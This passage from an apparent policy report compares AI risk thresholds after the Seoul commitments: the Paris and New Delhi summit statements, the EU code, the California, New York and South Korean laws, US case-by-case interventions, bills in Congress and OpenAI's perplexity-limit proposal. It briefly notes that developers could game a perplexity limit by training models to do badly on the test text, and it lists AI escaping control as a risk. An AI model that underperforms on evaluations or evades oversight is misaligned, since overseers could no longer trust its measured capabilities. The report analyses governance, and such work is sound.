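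The full paper also came too late for the ministers. It appeared in August 2025, six months after the Paris summit, and contains no proposed threshold. The researchers had presented preliminary findings to an OECD expert group in November 2024, according to the group's meeting summary (OECD (2025)).

### Paris and New Delhi

At the Paris summit, the UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD held their expert meeting on thresholds. Some participants thought AI was too new for the precise limits used in nuclear power and aviation, and others replied that nuclear power had also been new when people began discussing limits for it. The OECD's account lists the questions that remained open, including how to measure each type of threshold and what to do when a model crosses one.

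The main summit had other priorities. RUSI, a British defence think tank, reports in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that organisations presented company safety frameworks away from the venue, in hotels around the city. In the final statement of the AI Action Summit (2025), countries commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there", but did not mention thresholds or the proposals that ministers had hoped to consider.

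Hersey (2025), in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*, quotes a slightly stronger early draft, in which countries committed to "a clear monitoring of the progress achieved" on the voluntary commitments. The 30 January draft in Transformer's *Leaked* lacks that promise and already has the final sentence word for word. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) shows that EU member states discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January, but not who asked for the change. The promised monitoring would have covered what companies had pledged, not the governments' own unfinished work.

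Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the statement. The countries included five of the six that are home to Seoul signatories. The sixth, the United States, refused to sign, as did Britain, which had co-hosted the Seoul summit. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reported the British government's complaint that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

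A year later in New Delhi, the United States, Britain and China all endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), as did 84 other countries. The participants recognised the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and appropriate policy frameworks, but again left out thresholds. So many endorsements were probably easier to collect because the declaration required little of anyone.

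### Four laws compared

Governments made more progress at home, where they did not need one another's agreement. The table compares the EU's code of practice, which companies can use to comply with its AI Act, with the laws of two American states and South Korea.

| | EU | California | New York | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training that brings a model within the rules | Above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ | At least 10²⁶, in the ministry's draft |
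| Harm that counts as catastrophic | No figure | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same | No figure |
| Who sets the capability thresholds | The company, under set conditions | The company | The company | Not specified |
| What the company must do about the risk | Proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable | Publish its own framework and comply with it | The same | Manage the risk |

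The numbers in the first row are government thresholds, but they determine which models face safety requirements without limiting how much risk those models may pose. Training a model with 10²⁷ operations breaks no limit in any of these places.

Computing power is easy to measure but is a poor guide to danger. The experts in the OECD survey agreed that computing power alone should not determine whether a model's risk is unacceptable. A fixed computing threshold also becomes outdated quickly. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter assumed that its rules would apply to between 5 and 15 companies, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the EU's computing threshold within a few years.

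### Europe's conditions

The EU code comes closest to regulating thresholds directly. Under Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's July 2025 *Safety & Security Chapter*, each company defines and justifies its own "risk tiers". The tiers must be measurable and refer to what a model can do, and at least one must be above the level the model has already reached. The company must also explain how its use of the tiers keeps the risks acceptable, both individually and together.

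The code also requires developers to leave an appropriate safety margin. It lists what the margin should allow for, such as tests that understate a model's abilities and safeguards that fail, but it does not fix a size. If a developer's threshold is a model breaking into five of twenty practice networks, and customers have usually managed about twice as much with its models as its own testers did, a sensible margin would lower the threshold to two or three.

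Under Measure 4.2, a company may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards and assess the model again, and where necessary restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The rule resembles the promise companies made in Seoul, except that a regulator can ask to see the reasoning. Companies give the EU AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, an unredacted copy of their framework within five business days of adopting or updating it.

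Analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, point out that providers still decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. They see the benefit as making providers decide in advance, so that they can't relax their tolerance when a particular model is ready. This is a real constraint, but a provider may still rewrite its framework between models if it gives the AI Office the new version and a change log explaining how and why it changed.

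Every company that follows the code must consider the same four risks and set capability tiers for each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Under the Seoul commitments, companies could choose which risks to consider and leave out any they thought unlikely.

The developer in the earlier example would call a risk intolerable only if its model gave an untrained person complete instructions for a virus able to kill a million people. That threshold met the Seoul commitments. Under the EU code, the developer would have to explain to the AI Office why a model just short of the threshold was acceptable, and officials could object that the tier was not "appropriate". However, they would have no official figure to cite. The code requires an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm would be, but it accepts ratings such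 as "moderate" or "critical" in place of numbers.

The code also requires a company's framework to describe whether outsiders, including governments, influence its decision to go ahead with a model, and by what process. This is similar to the disclosure promise made in Seoul but narrower, because it covers the decision about a model and not where the tiers lie.

### California and New York define a catastrophe

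*California SB 53* (2025), enacted on 29 September, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to a single incident causing harm on the scale shown in the table. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

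The legislature set a threshold for how bad an outcome has to be, but not for how probable it has to be. If a developer estimates a one in 1,000 chance each year that its model will contribute to an attack that kills 60 people, the death toll is clearly high enough to count. The developer must first judge whether a one in 1,000 chance is "material", and a court may judge it later.

Even a partial threshold puts some pressure on companies. The law requires each large developer to describe how it defines thresholds for identifying models that could pose a catastrophic risk. A threshold set at a million deaths would miss nearly all such models, so it would be hard to defend. But nobody approves the thresholds, and the law does not prohibit a company from releasing a model that crosses one.

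The legislature also settled the baseline for comparison, on which companies disagree. Its definition excludes risks from information that people could already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind, such as a textbook. A developer therefore can't discount the risk from information its model provides merely because a competitor's similar model already provides it.

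The biggest change may be that California law requires developers to comply with their own frameworks or face civil penalties, whereas a company that ignored its thresholds after Seoul risked only embarrassment. This gives companies a reason to keep their thresholds vague, since a vague promise is harder to break. A company can also loosen its thresholds, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

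New York initially took a different approach, in a State Senate bill that required developers to describe how they would test whether a model posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Lawyers and courts are used to deciding what is unreasonable, so this wording might eventually have led to an outside standard for how much risk is too much. In March 2026 the state repealed that version and replaced it with the current text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

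The final law largely follows California's. It uses the same figures for catastrophic risk, and the thresholds are again those "used by the large frontier developer", as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* sets out. According to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. A new state office can write further rules, particularly on reporting and publication. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

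### South Korea's law

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reports that this made it the first country to set safety requirements for what the law calls high-performance AI.

These requirements appear in Article 32, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. The science ministry announced that they would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that operators of such systems may have to run a risk management plan and protect users throughout the system's life. These duties require operators to have a process but do not set a level of risk that they must stay below.

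The computing figure may not have become law. Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that in December 2025 the ministry said it would finalise the decree that fills in the act's details largely as drafted, while suspending fines for a time. But Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* describes a final decree without the safety provisions the ministry had announced, while the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* describes a decree in force with baseline safety obligations. Until someone reconciles these accounts, 10²⁶ is best treated as the threshold the ministry said it would set.

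### Washington decides case by case

In 2026 the US government began to intervene in AI model releases. A June executive order invited companies to let officials examine leading models for up to 30 days before launch, but stated that this was not a licence requirement. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at officials' request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) recounts these events and concludes that the result works like licensing.

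This is far more than the input that companies promised to take in Seoul. Anthropic had decided that its models were fit for release, and its home government overruled it for nearly three weeks. But the order applied to two models and did not set a threshold. Suppose an agency blocks a model that broke into eight practice networks. The developer can't tell from that decision whether its next model, which breaks into seven, will also be blocked, and neither can a rival whose model breaks into nine but refuses most hacking requests.

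Officials have good reasons to decide case by case. They can take account of secret intelligence and avoid committing to a number that the next generation of models makes useless. Nuclear inspectors also judge each plant separately, but in Britain they did so after the regulator had published what it considered tolerable, so operators and the public could compare a decision with a standard. No such comparison was possible in Washington. As of early November, the administration was declining to disclose how its testing arrangement worked, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). Officials may have an unpublished threshold of their own.

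On 29 September President Trump and a group of companies signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) explains that the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until 31 December to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

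The accord could matter a good deal for thresholds, depending on what those standards contain. If they include a maximum level of risk, or even a list of capabilities that require particular safeguards, the companies will have a common threshold for the first time. If they cover only who signs off a release, who keeps the records and similar matters, auditors will check only whether each company has followed its own rules.

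### The bills in Congress

The US Congress had passed no law on such thresholds by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator within the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would create the regulator without setting binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

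All three would move the final decision from the company to the state. They would not necessarily produce a published threshold, since a regulator can approve or block models one at a time, much as the Commerce Department did in June. A limit on the speed of progress would be a new kind of threshold. It could stop a model that was too large a step beyond the last one, even if the model was harmless in itself, to give everyone more time to test it and prepare.

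The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would take the most direct approach by outlawing superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Congress would set the threshold itself, based on capability, and no safeguard would make a banned system acceptable. Deciding where to set that threshold is difficult. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026) that the bill would cover systems already in use.

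### A common limit measured by perplexity

Companies have made proposals too. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI developers to agree on limits to how far their models may surpass human abilities. The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before exceeding each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring progress by perplexity.

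Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the n words that actually came next, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model gives two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4. This is the same average uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and models that predict text better have generally been more capable in other ways.

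This approach is attractive because one number would apply to every developer. For example, developers could agree not to go below a perplexity of 6 on a certain secret collection of texts without showing that their safeguards were good enough, with the next limit set at 5.5. (Both figures are invented.) An outsider with access to the models could check compliance in an afternoon, but could not check so quickly whether a model gives "meaningful" help with a biological weapon.

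Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error on tasks.

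The objections are easier to see with two models that both score 6, one of which its developer has also trained for months on hacking exercises. That model may be far better at breaking into networks, but the extra training need not have improved its predictions of ordinary text, so the limit applies to both models in the same way. A developer close to the limit would therefore have an incentive to shift its effort from improving prediction to reinforcement learning. It could also train a model to do badly on the kind of text used in the test.

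Respondents to the OECD's survey had a similar worry about thresholds in general, that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Perplexity is especially vulnerable to this because it measures how well a model predicts text, which is much further from any feared harm than help with weapons is. A perplexity limit might still be useful for triggering closer inspection, as governments already use computing power, with other thresholds used to decide whether a model is safe to release.

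On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always remain in control of AI, which recalls the example of evading oversight that ministers gave in 2024. His office's *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026) sets out plans for a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, independent checks, and the disclosure of risks and incidents.
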